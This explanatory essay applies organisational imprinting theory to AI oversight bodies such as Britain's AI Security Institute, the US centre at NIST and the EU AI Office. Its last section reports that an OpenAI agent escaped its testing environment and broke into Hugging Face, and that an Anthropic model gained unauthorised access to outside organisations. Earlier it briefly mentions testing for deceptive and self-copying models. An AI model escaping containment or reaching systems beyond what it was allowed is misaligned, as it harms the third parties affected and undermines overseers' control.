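# How founding conditions shape the long-run behaviour of AI oversight bodies

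## What is organisational imprinting, and which AI bodies does it concern?

Organisational imprinting is the idea that an organisation takes on features of its surroundings at its founding and keeps them after those surroundings change. Sociologists and management scholars use it to explain why companies, industries and public agencies of different ages differ in ways that their present circumstances do not account for. It may also apply to the bodies that test and oversee advanced artificial intelligence, most of which began work in 2022 or later. If it does, decisions that a few people made in a hurry in 2023 may still shape how governments check AI decades from now. Otherwise, those decisions matter much less than who holds office and how much money they allot.

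Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023, is a small example. On 14 February 2025, under a different governing party, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He called the change a renewed focus, but also said that the institute's work "won't change" (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Much did stay the same. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the institute before the renaming and still does, according to its staff list, and its chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, has been there since the beginning. The institute kept Inspect, the open-source software it had released in 2024 for running its tests. AI companies continued to share unreleased models by agreement, which no law requires them to do (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second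 Act*).

This continuity is weak evidence of imprinting, because people and software often last fifteen months in any organisation. The agenda also changed, since the 2023 plan included testing for biased outputs and the 2025 announcement excluded bias as a focus.

### Goslings, builders and a definition

Scholars commonly use the definition of organisational imprinting that Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave in a 2013 review of the research. By their definition, an organisation goes through a short sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence, and it acquires characteristics that reflect prominent features of its environment. Those characteristics then persist even though the environment changes significantly.

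The definition excludes a habit that staff picked up gradually over twenty years, however stubborn it is. It also excludes a feature that has lasted only because nothing around it has changed, since its persistence is untested. A merger or deep reorganisation after the founding can open another sensitive period (a refounding), so an old agency may carry several imprints from different decades.

The term "imprinting" comes from zoology. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz described how goslings hatched in an incubator attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw, which was Lorenz, and kept following him instead of a goose. The attachment formed within a brief period and lasted. The analogy with organisations is limited. Biology determines when a gosling's imprinting period ends, but nobody can say in advance how long an organisation's will last, and its members can notice an old habit and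 decide to drop it.

Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea to sociology in 1965, in a chapter that did not use the word "imprinting". He asked why kinds of organisation that arose at different times differed from the start. As Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* summarises it, he attributed the differences to the economic and technical conditions of the day, the elites who controlled the resources a new organisation needed, and the organisation's ties to the labour market.

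Stinchcombe's own example was the building trade, which he set out again in *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, part of his selected papers. Specialised craftsmen, subcontractors for each craft, craft unions and a contract between builder and client took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. This arrangement depended on dense settlement, guild-like training outside the family, enforceable contracts and workers free to move between employers. Factories later transformed most other production, but builders largely kept the old arrangement.

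Stinchcombe offered more than one reason why the craft form lasted in building, and the reasons support different conclusions. One is that the form suits the problems of building. In that case people might well invent it again today, and its age does not explain why it survives. The other reasons are that tradition and vested interests protect it, and that some organisations can keep an outdated structure because no competitor would take advantage of it. Only these other reasons give the founding period an influence of its own on the present. They also fit public agencies rather well, since a government seldom runs two rival safety testers and closes the worse one.

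### What imprinting is not

Three neighbouring ideas also describe the past weighing on the present, and people often run them together with imprinting.

Path dependence is a process in which a sequence of events makes one course ever harder to leave. It needs no formative period. Inspect may be an instance: several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and every group that trains its staff on the software and writes its tests for it has one more reason not to switch. The lock-in would work the same way if the British team had released Inspect in the institute's tenth year. (A founding choice can of course be the first step on such a path, in which case both descriptions apply.)

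A cohort effect is a lasting difference between groups that started at different times. For instance, graduates who enter work during a recession tend to earn less for years than those who enter during a boom. Imprinting is only one possible cause of this pattern. The recession graduates may have absorbed cautious habits in their first jobs, or their employers may have calculated every later rise from a lower starting salary.

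Inertia is resistance to change, whatever the origin of the feature that persists. An agency that keeps a computer system it bought in its thirtieth year because replacing it would be expensive shows inertia but not imprinting. Imprinting is a more demanding claim because it requires explaining where the feature came from as well as why it stayed.

### What an AI oversight body does

The central activity is evaluation. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding plan from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defined this as a thorough assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. A pre-deployment evaluation is one that takes place before the public can use the model.

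In a typical test, the company gives the testers access to a model. The testers pick an ability that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a protected computer network, and write tasks that require it. They run the model on each task repeatedly, often with software tools attached so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. They then score the results and compare them with those of earlier models or skilled people. In a variant called an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it with ordinary sources, and the testers measure the difference. Other staff test the safeguards by looking for wording that gets the model to provide what its makers trained it to refuse.

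The British plan named four areas for early tests:

- abilities that help with misuse, including cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons
- effects on society, such as manipulation and discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of human control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

If a model completes a dangerous task in such a test without exploiting a flaw in the test, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may only have prompted it badly. DSIT acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do. It accordingly wrote that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions, which stayed with the companies.

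Besides testing, oversight bodies carry out research. The AI Security Institute studies how to keep control of systems that are somewhat misaligned (they do not reliably behave as intended), and is putting more than £15 million into outside grants. Oversight bodies also write standards and guidance, which are nearly always voluntary. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a draft guide to measuring uplift open for public comment until February 2027. Some bodies help to produce shared tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale AI had published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the American centre. Oversight bodies also advise ministers, sometimes in public. At the end of November, the British institute's directors published a letter to the prime minister (de Zoete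 and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Only a few oversight bodies can enforce rules.

### Institutes, regulators and independent evaluators

Government institutes test and advise with the standing of the state but have no power to compel. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the British institute "is not a regulator", so it is an oversight body only in a loose sense. It is still the largest institute of this kind, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

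Its American counterpart is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The latest name follows President Trump's campaign to have people call AI "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign systems and, unusually for a safety tester, represents American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. Cavanaugh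 and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries other than Britain, including France and Japan.

Regulators have legal powers. The main one created for AI is the European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission set up internally in 2024. It supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. China instead gave the job largely to an existing internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which requires security assessments of many chatbots and similar services before the public can use them.

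Independent evaluators work outside government. METR, a California nonprofit that grew out of a project begun in 2022, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks for signs that models deceive the people who run them. Neither can order a company to do anything, and unlike a government institute, neither has a minister who can raise its requests with a company's chief executive.

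### Four early choices, and a rival explanation

Four kinds of early decision seem most likely to leave an imprint on these bodies. The first is staffing. The British founders designed their institute "like a startup in the government" and recruited partly from the industry it tests. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, played a leading role in establishing the institute and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The second is the mission, which in Britain's founding plan was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The third is whether a body publishes its findings by default or only when the company and the government are comfortable. The fourth is the body's ties to AI companies, above all the voluntary access agreement, under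 which a company lets evaluators test its models although no law requires it.

The rival explanation is that current politics, money and crises drive an agency's behaviour, and that its founding no longer matters much. The recent record of the US centre for AI safety seems to fit, since it can be understood without knowing about the centre's first months. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that officials hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and that the successor resigned after a few months. The centre has lost other staff and stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, although NIST still issues guidance under the centre's name. Two former officials told Burke that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's allocation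 is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Foreign and domestic politics have also affected Britain's institute. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. The prime minister had already merged the institute's parent department with the business department in July (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now places the institute in the Cabinet Office.

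A defender of imprinting could reply that politicians can push these bodies around partly because the founders gave them no statutory footing (existence and powers set out in legislation) and relied on company goodwill, so the exposure to politics is itself a founding feature. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the American centre into law, which suggests that some legislators see the lack of statutory footing as a weakness worth fixing. The reply has merit, but if stability and instability both count as imprints, the theory can fit any outcome. To be useful, it has to specify which feature should last and what change in circumstances that feature should survive.

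The AI bodies are too young to show how founding conditions affect behaviour over the long run. The British institute began as a taskforce in 2023, and even METR's origins date only to 2022. Long-run evidence has to come from companies that researchers have followed over decades, and from older regulators such as the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1974. The comparison is imperfect because the commission had legal powers from the start and oversaw reactors that took years to build, while an AI institute tests products that their makers may replace within months, on terms the makers can withdraw.

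## How is an imprint detected, and how strong is the evidence from other organisations?

To detect an imprint, a researcher has to observe the same feature at least twice, and one organisation is rarely enough. The full test goes like this:

1. Choose a feature, such as how formal an organisation's hiring rules are, and measure it at founding. Record the surroundings that might have produced it.
2. Wait until those surroundings have changed.
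3. Measure the feature again.
4. Compare organisations whose present conditions are similar but whose founding conditions differed, and see whether the founding conditions still predict the feature.

With enough organisations, step 4 becomes a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with an outcome:

*later feature = a + b × founding condition + c × present conditions + error*

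If b is clearly different from zero, organisations with the same size, budget and leadership today still differ according to how they began. If b is about zero, how they began explains nothing beyond what present conditions already explain.

Suppose two governments each set up an AI testing institute, one staffed by university researchers and the other by company engineers. Ten years later, both have the same budget, the same legal powers and ministers with equally little interest in publication. If the first institute still publishes far more of its results, its founding is a possible explanation, but two institutes aren't enough to confirm it because they will differ in many other ways. If both publish the same amount, the first institute's university origins have had no lasting effect on publication, even if many professors still work there.

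In step 4, it is hard to choose which present conditions to include. For example, a founder who likes written rules may pick a successor with the same taste. Holding the successor's taste constant then removes some of the founder's real influence from b, but leaving it out may let b pick up influences unrelated to the founding. Reporting both versions is probably the best option.

### How the test goes wrong

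Researchers mostly study organisations that still exist, which can distort their estimates of how long early habits last. For example, if 50 of 100 agencies abandon their original way of working within ten years, and governments close 40 of those 50 but none of the others, 60 agencies remain. A survey of them would find that 50 (83%) still work as they did at the start, although only 50% of the original 100 did. If governments closed the rigid agencies instead, the survey would understate how long early habits last. Researchers can avoid this bias by studying every organisation that opened in a given period, including those that have since closed.

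Founders also choose their environments. An entrepreneur who likes hierarchy may go into a business such as medical devices, where regulators demand a lot of paperwork. If the company is still hierarchical twenty years later, the paperwork alone may explain it. It therefore helps to study founding conditions that founders did not choose. Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang came close to this in *Acquisitions as Exaptation* (2010), a study of American banks. Some states used to let banks open branches and others did not. Banks founded where branches were legal had to learn to run scattered offices, and Marquis and Huang argued that this skill later helped them buy and absorb other banks. Few founders can have chosen their state with those later mergers in mind.

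Almost any continuity can look like an imprint in hindsight, and this is the most important trap for a young field to avoid. An agency has hundreds of features, from its organisation chart to the way its staff write memos. If chance and convenience preserve one in ten for thirty years, an agency that began with 200 features will still have 20 of them, and a patient historian can find something in the founding years that resembles each. Researchers can guard against this by naming the feature, and the part of the environment it came from, before looking at what lasted.

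### Founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley

The best-known attempt at the test began at Stanford University in the 1990s. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) described 100 high-technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, all in their first decade. The researchers asked founders and others who had helped launch the firms what ideas they had started with about employing people. Each founder had a blueprint, a model of how people should be hired, motivated and supervised. The blueprints varied along three dimensions, and five combinations covered most of the firms.

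| Blueprint | What keeps employees attached | What the founder hires for | What keeps work under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Specific skills | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | Belonging to the company | Fit with the company | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Specific skills | Formal rules |
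| Autocracy | Money | Specific skills | The boss, directly |

Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) found in *Building the iron cage* that the founder's blueprint predicted managerial intensity, meaning how heavily a company later relied on managers and administrators. Companies whose founders had a bureaucratic blueprint built more administration than otherwise similar companies, and the difference was especially marked when they were compared with companies with a commitment blueprint. The researchers also classified the blueprint of each company's current chief executive and found that the founder's was the better predictor. This is the comparison that step 4 calls for, and a sceptic about imprinting would have expected the current chief executive's blueprint to predict better.

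Companies with proportionately more women in their first year also bureaucratised less. Baron and colleagues estimated that a company with 25% more women would have about 80% of the managerial intensity. They had made no prediction about gender because existing theories conflicted, so this finding deserves less trust than the blueprint result, which they had predicted.

The study has two weaknesses. Founders described their original intentions some years after starting the company, and people tend to remember the past as more like the present than it was. A founder who now runs a rule-bound company may recall having wanted one. The companies were also young. The study is good evidence that a founder's plan can survive growth and a change of boss, but a company's first decade is a short period for testing whether the plan also survives a change of era.

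If a blueprint is deeply embedded in an organisation, replacing it should be disruptive. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found that when leaders of high-technology start-ups switched to a different blueprint, more employees left, and their departures damaged the company's performance. Hannan and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational Identities and the Hazard of Change*, found that Silicon Valley companies that altered their blueprint ran a higher risk of failure. They linked this risk to identity, meaning what people inside and outside take the organisation to be. A change that challenges an established identity confuses people and often angers them. They used an example from earlier work by Michael Hannan and John Freeman. A university changes its textbooks constantly without objection, but moving from a liberal arts curriculum to vocational training would be extraordinarily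 difficult, because the curriculum defines the university and determines which departments get money.

Another explanation is that companies in trouble are more likely to abandon their employment model, and would have lost staff and failed anyway. Researchers can adjust for visible signs of trouble, such as falling revenue, but not for what managers knew and kept to themselves.

The finding on blueprint changes also makes the survivor problem worse. If companies that change their blueprint are more likely to fail, any sample of older companies will contain too many that never changed, much as in the example of the 100 agencies.

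In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), M. Diane Burton and Christine Beckman looked for imprints in individual jobs. They followed functional positions in young firms, such as head of marketing, and compared the first holder's background with those of the successors. When the first holder's background was unusual for the post, all the successors left sooner, plausibly because the first holder had shaped the job around a set of skills that few candidates shared. The successors who lasted longest had backgrounds that were both normal for the profession and similar to the first holder's. Resembling the first holder helped even when the first holder's background was unusual, so the firm's own history mattered more than the profession's norms for the job.

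All five of these studies drew on the same Stanford research project, which covered one kind of firm in one region during one boom. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be.

### Finance offices and an opera house

The research closest to AI oversight bodies concerns the finance departments and comptrollers' offices that do the accounting and auditing for American cities, counties and states. In *The process of bureaucratization*, Meyer and Brown (1977) examined whether the era in which such an agency began was related to how formal its personnel procedures were. By Stinchcombe's reasoning, an agency that opened before the movement for a merit-based civil service would have begun with fewer written rules on hiring than one that opened afterwards, and might never quite catch up. Meyer and Brown found that both the era of origin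 and the agency's present environment mattered, which makes this mixed evidence for imprinting.

Marshall Meyer's *Change in Public Bureaucracies* (1979) followed 240 of these agencies over time and found their structures much less stable than the stereotype of bureaucracy suggests. How strongly the environment affected an agency depended on its leadership, how much territory it claimed as its own, and whether it had survived intact or been replaced or reorganised. Even so, Meyer predicts in the introduction that readers will come to distrust theories that claim to describe all organisations without regard to their histories and settings.

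So in the best public-sector evidence, origins had some effect on agencies, but the agencies' structures kept changing. That should lower expectations that founding structures will last in AI bodies. Meyer describes the work of finance offices as routine and rarely controversial, so old structures should survive there more easily than almost anywhere else in government. A body that tests frontier AI models gets far more attention from politicians.

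Victoria Johnson's *What Is Organizational Imprinting?* (2007) is a historical study of one organisation, the Paris Opera. In 1669 the poet Pierre Perrin obtained from Louis XIV the exclusive right to stage opera in French. Perrin presented the venture as an academy, modelled on the learned academies the crown already sponsored, although it would support itself by selling tickets, like a commercial theatre. Johnson argued that Perrin chose and combined elements from the available models, within the limits of what the king and his ministers would approve, rather than the environment simply stamping itself on the new organisation. The Opera remained a privileged royal academy after Perrin lost control of it to the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully in 1672.

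A single case cannot give an estimate of b, because there is no second opera house that began differently to compare it with. Johnson does examine step 1 more closely. At a founding, the founder chooses and a patron can refuse, and either may be the true source of a feature that later scholars attribute to "the times". Johnson also separates how a feature gets into an organisation from why it stays there.

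### What carries an imprint

In *Inertia and Public Bureaucracy*, Naseer and Heine apply imprinting theory to government and name three forces that keep early features in place: inertia, institutionalisation and vested interests. Studies of top managers suggest a fourth, selective hiring.

Inertia here comes largely from the cost of switching. An organisation has bought equipment, trained staff and fitted its procedures to one another, and it cannot recover that investment if it switches. Procedures that depend on each other are particularly hard to change, because altering one disrupts others. For example, an AI institute that changed how it scores tests could no longer compare new models with old ones.

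Institutionalisation is less tangible. Scott (1987), in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*, traces one influential account to the sociologist Philip Selznick, who held that to institutionalise something is to "infuse" it with value. Staff come to value a practice for its own sake, beyond its usefulness for the task. In a related account, they stop seeing the practice as a choice and treat it as a fact about the world.

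Laboratory experiments have produced something like an imprint. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) put small groups in a dark room and asked them to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, and its apparent movement was an optical illusion. Some members were confederates of the experimenters, who gave absurdly large estimates. The experimenters replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, then kept replacing the longest-serving member after every round. Estimates stayed inflated for four or five "generations" of participants after the last confederate left, though the inflation gradually shrank. In a variation by Lynne Zucker (1977), participants who believed that they held an office in an organisation passed on the inflated estimate with less loss than other participants did.

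These experiments avoid the problem of founders choosing their environments, because the experimenters decided which groups got the confederates. They also show that an arbitrary standard can survive a complete change of personnel, even when it has no practical use and nobody benefits from it. However, judging lights for an afternoon is very different from running a public agency for thirty years.

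People who gained influence under the first arrangement have a vested interest in defending it, and that influence gives them the means to do so.

In selective hiring, organisations recruit people who resemble their existing members. *Founding the Future* (Beckman and Burton, 2008) traced top management teams in young companies from founding to their first sale of shares to the public. The founding team's earlier work experience and the first set of management posts both constrained how the team later developed. Teams with narrow experience had trouble adding new kinds of expertise, probably because a group of engineers, for example, knows other engineers and can judge their ability, but may not notice that it needs a lawyer.

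Researchers can tell the mechanisms apart by what makes a feature disappear. A feature that survives through inertia should disappear once someone puts in the money and effort to change it. One protected by vested interests should disappear when the people who benefit from it lose power. An institutionalised practice may survive both changes, with staff defending it even when it is easy to drop and benefits no one. A feature sustained by selective hiring should weaken when recruits start to come from somewhere new, even if the founders remain.

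Economists in the tradition of William Niskanen assume that officials want the largest budget they can get. Naseer and Heine keep this assumption in a choice model where the initial and current states of the world each determine which policies are feasible. In the model, early choices constrain how officials pursue bigger budgets, so two equally self-interested officials may behave differently because their agencies have different pasts. If this is right, a reform aimed only at self-interest will not address the effects of an agency's past. The paper is theoretical, but it makes clear that self-interest and imprinting can operate together.

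### Imprints that fade, grow or pile up

In *What's Past Is Prologue* (2015), Zeki Simsek, Brian Fox and Ciaran Heavey reviewed 119 studies and divided the life of an imprint into its genesis (how the feature got in), its metamorphosis (what happened to it afterwards) and its manifestations (the effects that researchers eventually measure). They criticised the field for using the idea loosely and neglecting metamorphosis. Researchers typically record conditions at founding and an outcome years later, find a correlation, and infer that an imprint must have connected the two.

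The middle part matters because an imprint can change. It can fade, as the estimates in the dark room did. It can grow, as when a slight early preference for one kind of recruit gives that kind a majority on the hiring panels. It can also acquire a new use, as when the banks' skill at running branches later helped them with takeovers.

In young organisations, it is hard to tell a founding effect that fades from one that lasts. Suppose that a founding difference between two groups of agencies shrinks by a tenth each year. After twenty years about 12% of it remains, which a researcher can easily distinguish from a difference that never shrinks. But 73% remains after three years, and with a handful of agencies and rough measurements, nobody could reliably tell that from 100%. Most AI oversight bodies are about three years old, so even a clear founding effect in one of them is weak evidence of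 how long the effect will last.

Each refounding may also add a new layer of imprints to the earlier ones. *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* calls these layers "sedimented" imprints and examines how they develop over time. Layering is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because when a feature doesn't match the founding, a supporter of the theory can always look for a later reorganisation that it does match. Researchers can guard against this only by identifying the sensitive periods independently, from evidence such as new legislation or a merger, before checking which features date from them.

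### From companies to public agencies

Most of the strong evidence is about firms, and public agencies differ from firms in ways that push in both directions.

A start-up whose founding habits no longer suit its market will probably go bankrupt, but a public agency can carry on, which should make imprints last longer in government. However, politicians can also cut imprints short by reorganising an agency, merging it or replacing its head for reasons unrelated to its performance, whereas a company's owners usually have a financial reason to leave a working arrangement alone. Meyer's evidence on finance agencies suggests that this political effect is large.

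Founders in government also control fewer of the choices that could leave an imprint. The Silicon Valley founders could decide how to pay, select and supervise people almost as they liked. The head of a new agency generally inherits civil service pay scales and recruitment rules, so what looks like the agency's founding character may come from the wider government and change when the government's rules do. The British institute had unusual freedom to hire like a start-up, so in this respect it is closer to the companies than an ordinary department would be.

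The evidence on the hazard of changing an employment model applies only partly to agencies. An agency that changes its basic model won't go out of business, so the finding about company failure has no direct counterpart, but the finding about staff departures does. Skilled staff in an AI institute can leave for a company at short notice, and if they joined for a particular way of working, *Labor Pains* gives some reason to expect that a sudden change will drive a number of them out. The finding about first jobholders seems to apply best, because agencies also have specialised posts that somebody has to be the first to fill.

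The research on firms applies more directly to evaluators outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research. They can run out of money and can choose their own employment models, and they are about as old as the companies in the Stanford sample were.

There is good evidence that founders' choices can persist through growth and new leadership for up to a decade in small technology companies. The evidence that they persist for longer than that in public agencies is weaker, and it shows that present circumstances often outweigh the founders' influence. For AI oversight bodies, it is reasonable to start by assuming that founding conditions have some effect on particular features, and to require evidence for any stronger claim.

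### A checklist for later cases

A case is good evidence of an imprint if the answer to every question below is yes. If several answers are no, it is safer to call the pattern "continuity".

1. Did the feature exist at founding, or at a reorganisation that can be dated independently, according to records from that time?
2. Can one point to the part of the surroundings, or the person, that it came from?
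3. Have those surroundings since changed enough that the feature could reasonably have disappeared?
4. Do present budgets, laws and leaders fail to explain the feature?
5. Did similar bodies with different beginnings turn out differently, counting those that closed?
6. Is there a visible mechanism, such as sunk costs or hiring from the same circle, that would keep the feature in place?
7. Could the case have come out in a way that would have counted against imprinting?

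## What conditions surrounded the first AI institutes, and how alike did they become?

Governments founded the first AI safety institutes when ministers were alarmed by a technology that few of their officials understood. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, thousands signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training stronger systems for six months. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain's then technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to DSIT's founding plan.

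Most of the people who could test the most advanced AI models worked for the companies that built them. DSIT observed that only a few private organisations were evaluating them, mostly inside the top companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. A government that wanted to check a model needed both the company's permission and engineers with the same skills.

No law in Britain or the United States made that permission unnecessary. In a March 2023 white paper, Britain left AI to existing regulators, and Congress had given no agency the power to inspect a model before release. Promises from companies partly made up for the lack of such a law. In July 2023, seven American companies told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts.

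### A taskforce in London

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020 under Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor who reported directly to the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, who led the AI taskforce, similarly reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Some of the British institute's early character may therefore come from the pandemic, when the government learned to value speed and outside leadership.

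The taskforce was originally supposed to work on safety, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the last two jobs stayed with DSIT, while the research team, the chair and the advisory board moved to the institute. This makes any imprint harder to date, because the chair and the route to ministers go back to the first months of the taskforce, but the narrower remit dates from November.

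The institute also inherited the taskforce's dependence on goodwill. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and DSIT wrote that it would seek the same for the institute. The government promised the institute priority use of public supercomputers and, if it could show that it still needed the money, continued annual funding until the end of the decade. DSIT described the institute as "established for the long-term", but Parliament passed no law to establish it.

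### An institute inside a standards agency

The United States announced its institute in the same week, during Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, put it inside NIST, an agency founded in 1901. NIST's technical standards are generally voluntary, so the new institute joined an agency already used to persuading companies rather than giving them orders.

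The US AI Safety Institute had a thin legal basis because no statute created it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI, and a 2020 law already directed the agency to work on AI standards and measurement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute could continue under NIST's general authority, so being part of NIST gave it some protection.

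The American institute was also poor. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that it had $10 million for 2024 and 2025 and around a dozen staff. Britain had started with more than ten times as much money. Both governments were responding to the same alarm, but Britain set up a unit close to the prime minister, while the United States added an office to an old agency.

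### The first wave

Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions that had an AI safety institute or something like one by the autumn of 2024. They put Britain, the United States and Japan in a "first wave". Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. All three institutes were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers, and their mandate was limited to the safety of advanced AI. Their central activity was evaluation, supported by research, standards and cooperation with other governments and with industry.

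All three had also taken part in the diplomacy leading up to the Bletchley summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. This looks like a good fit for Stinchcombe's claim that organisations founded in the same period resemble each other because their founders draw on the same resources and ideas.

The fit is weaker than it first appears. Araujo and colleagues set out to describe a cluster of similar institutes, so the similarity of the British, American and Japanese institutes is partly a result of how they were chosen. The other four jurisdictions (the EU, Singapore, Canada and France) either had a different kind of body or had published too little to classify. The institutes within the cluster also differed, with Britain and the United States putting more emphasis on technical research, while Japan and the United States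 worked on standards.

The institutes' sizes in this period are also hard to compare. Araujo and colleagues list Britain's funding as £100 million until 2030, but DSIT had promised annual funding on top of that initial sum. Their figure of $37 million for Singapore is the amount the host centre received in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### Later institutes

Later institutes differed more in form than in power.

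| Country | Date | Host | Main role at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | Research and testing methods |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Funding research, testing |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute, under the science ministry | Testing, research and policy advice |
| France | January 2025 | Existing state bodies, coordinated by the national security secretariat | Evaluation and research |
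| India | Announced January 2025 | IT ministry | Research through a network of universities and other partners |
| China | February 2025 | Association of universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes | Exchange with other countries |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Testing and advice to regulators |

None of the first AI institutes began with the power to make a company hand over a model. Most had modest budgets. Canada set aside C$50 million and Australia about A$30 million, each over several years.

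South Korea came closest to a different design. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law provides for the institute by name. This gives the Korean institute a statutory basis that its British counterpart lacks, but the science ministry enforces the law.

France, India and China mostly linked existing laboratories instead of building a large new one. China's arrangement differs most from the British model. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in an earlier Chinese AI Safety Network, which had no Chinese-language website. The association that followed in 2025 has more prominent members, but its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. The Cyberspace Administration still holds the power to block a chatbot within China.

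Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a second wave of institutes might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, perhaps starting with France's summit in early 2025. The French and Indian bodies partly fit this pattern. Australia's does not, since it was announced as a fairly conventional "AI Safety Institute" nine months after Britain had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, the first of its kind.

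### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, less than three months after Bletchley (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The Commission faced the same few companies and the same shortage of experts as London and Washington, but it had a law on the way. It had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by December 2023 negotiators had added rules for general-purpose models and agreed on the main terms.

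The duties of general-purpose model makers applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then the AI Office's approach was "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A voluntary code of practice let companies show that they complied. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. So even the EU's regulator worked with these companies largely by consent for its first two and a half years.

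The office can question companies and test their models, and it can now also require them to reduce a risk. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The detailed procedure followed on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules on how a company must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond before any fine.

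The office has mainly used these powers to request information. Its first formal requests, sent on 24 August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The first serious test came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A first-wave institute could only have made another voluntary request.

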